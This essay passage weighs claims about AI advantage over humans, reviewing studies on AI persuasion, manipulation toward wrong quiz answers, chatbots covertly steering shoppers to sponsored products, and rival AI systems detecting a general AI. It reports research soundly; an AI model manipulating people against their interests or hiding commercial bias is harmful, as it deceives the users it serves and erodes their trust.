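Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an AI acting on its own would face people with AI systems, so comparing it with unaided people exaggerates its advantage. But those people need an AI that is nearly as good, that they can trust, and that they have time to consult. If theirs is much weaker, the advantage remains. If the people add nothing to what their AI can do, the contest is between two AI systems.

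### Persuasion as a test

As with forecasting, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They consider the self-interest condition essential and often overlooked. In some earlier tests, people lost nothing by agreeing with the AI, and in others they gave up a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do willingly.

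*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. In its main studies, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI, then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further still.

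The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After eight hours of practice, their average shift was 9.7 points, still 4.1 behind the AI. The standard deviation in persuasive skill between people was only about 0.7 points, and the best person's estimated effect was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

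So people were not close to the best possible performance on this task, yet luck still dominates each conversation. The margins of error suggest that the shift in one listener's opinion varies by a little over 20 points around the average. If an elite debater and the AI each talk to one randomly chosen listener, the AI will produce the larger shift only about 56% of the time, about as often as the better baseball team wins a game. If they each talk to 100 listeners, the AI's average shift will be larger about 92% of the time.

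Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached group vanished, which suggests it was then about as persuasive as a well-prepared expert. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that AI would be much better at the underlying skill, but not their view that speed is irrelevant in most areas.

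Between five and ten months later, the AI's effect on those who answered a follow-up survey had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. An advantage in one conversation may therefore matter less than the number of conversations. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, describes research that estimated the cost of persuading a voter at $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods, though the traditional methods were easier to use on a large scale.

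Opinions also don't reliably predict actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people in which AI persuaded some of them to sign real petitions and donate money, but its effects on attitudes didn't correlate with its effects on behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested donations, by letting listeners give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that this, too, was a small gift to charity.

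*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that comes closer to their condition. People earned money for correct answers in a quiz, so being persuaded of a wrong answer could cost them money. The persuader was either the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with a financial incentive. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, people chose it 46% of the time with Claude and 35% with a human. But the human persuaders were ordinary online workers, not trained professionals, and the quiz takers didn't know they were acting against their interests. Nobody has yet combined expert persuaders with a serious loss for the listener, so the prediction remains largely untested.

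Google DeepMind's results suggest that an AI's ability to get people to commit money depends on what the money is for. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) compared talking to an AI with reading one-sided information cards, using 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The AI could change beliefs about public policy, finance and health more than the cards could. It made people significantly more willing to commit money only in finance, where they could invest a small bonus in the strategy they had just chosen. Since the study had no human persuaders, it can't show whether a person would have done as well.

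Listeners can also learn whom to trust, if they find out who was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of conversations with an AI that always argued for the wrong answer. Those who saw the correct answer after each conversation ended up following the AI's advice 21% of the time, compared with 48% for those who didn't. In the quiz experiment, too, Claude's influence declined over repeated questions, while the human persuaders' did not.

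In many areas this feedback arrives late or never. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), only 22.3% of shoppers who talked to a chatbot that was steering them towards sponsored products noticed any bias. An AI's advantage in persuasion may therefore last longest where people can't easily check its advice.

### AI against AI

Several AI systems may be far better than people but almost equal to one another. The paradox of skill would then apply again, and luck would largely decide which AI wins, even though a person would almost never beat any of them. Suppose a person has a skill of 10, two AI systems have skills of 30 and 31, and each competitor's luck has a standard deviation of 5. The better AI beats the person 99.9% of the time but beats the other AI only 56% of the time.

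Skill can also converge while AI is catching up with people, and how long that takes varies widely. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* estimates that chess programs took about forty years to go from a rating of 1,300 to 2,800, and that Go programs took around 25 years to cover most of the human range. In the quiz game *Jeopardy!*, programs took two or three years to go from the level of a weaker champion to beating the best. Forecasting bots went from well behind the professionals to level with them in little more than a year.

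Rival systems can limit an AI's advantage without matching its general ability, if they are better at the task that decides the contest. Sotala points out that people will already have many specialised AI systems by the time a general one exists, and that some of these might detect it and respond. He leaves open how much difference they would make.

If two political campaigns use equally persuasive AI, neither gains much advantage over the other, even if both AIs are far more persuasive than human canvassers. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies supplying the AI could still influence the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for. That would give the companies a power that neither campaign has.
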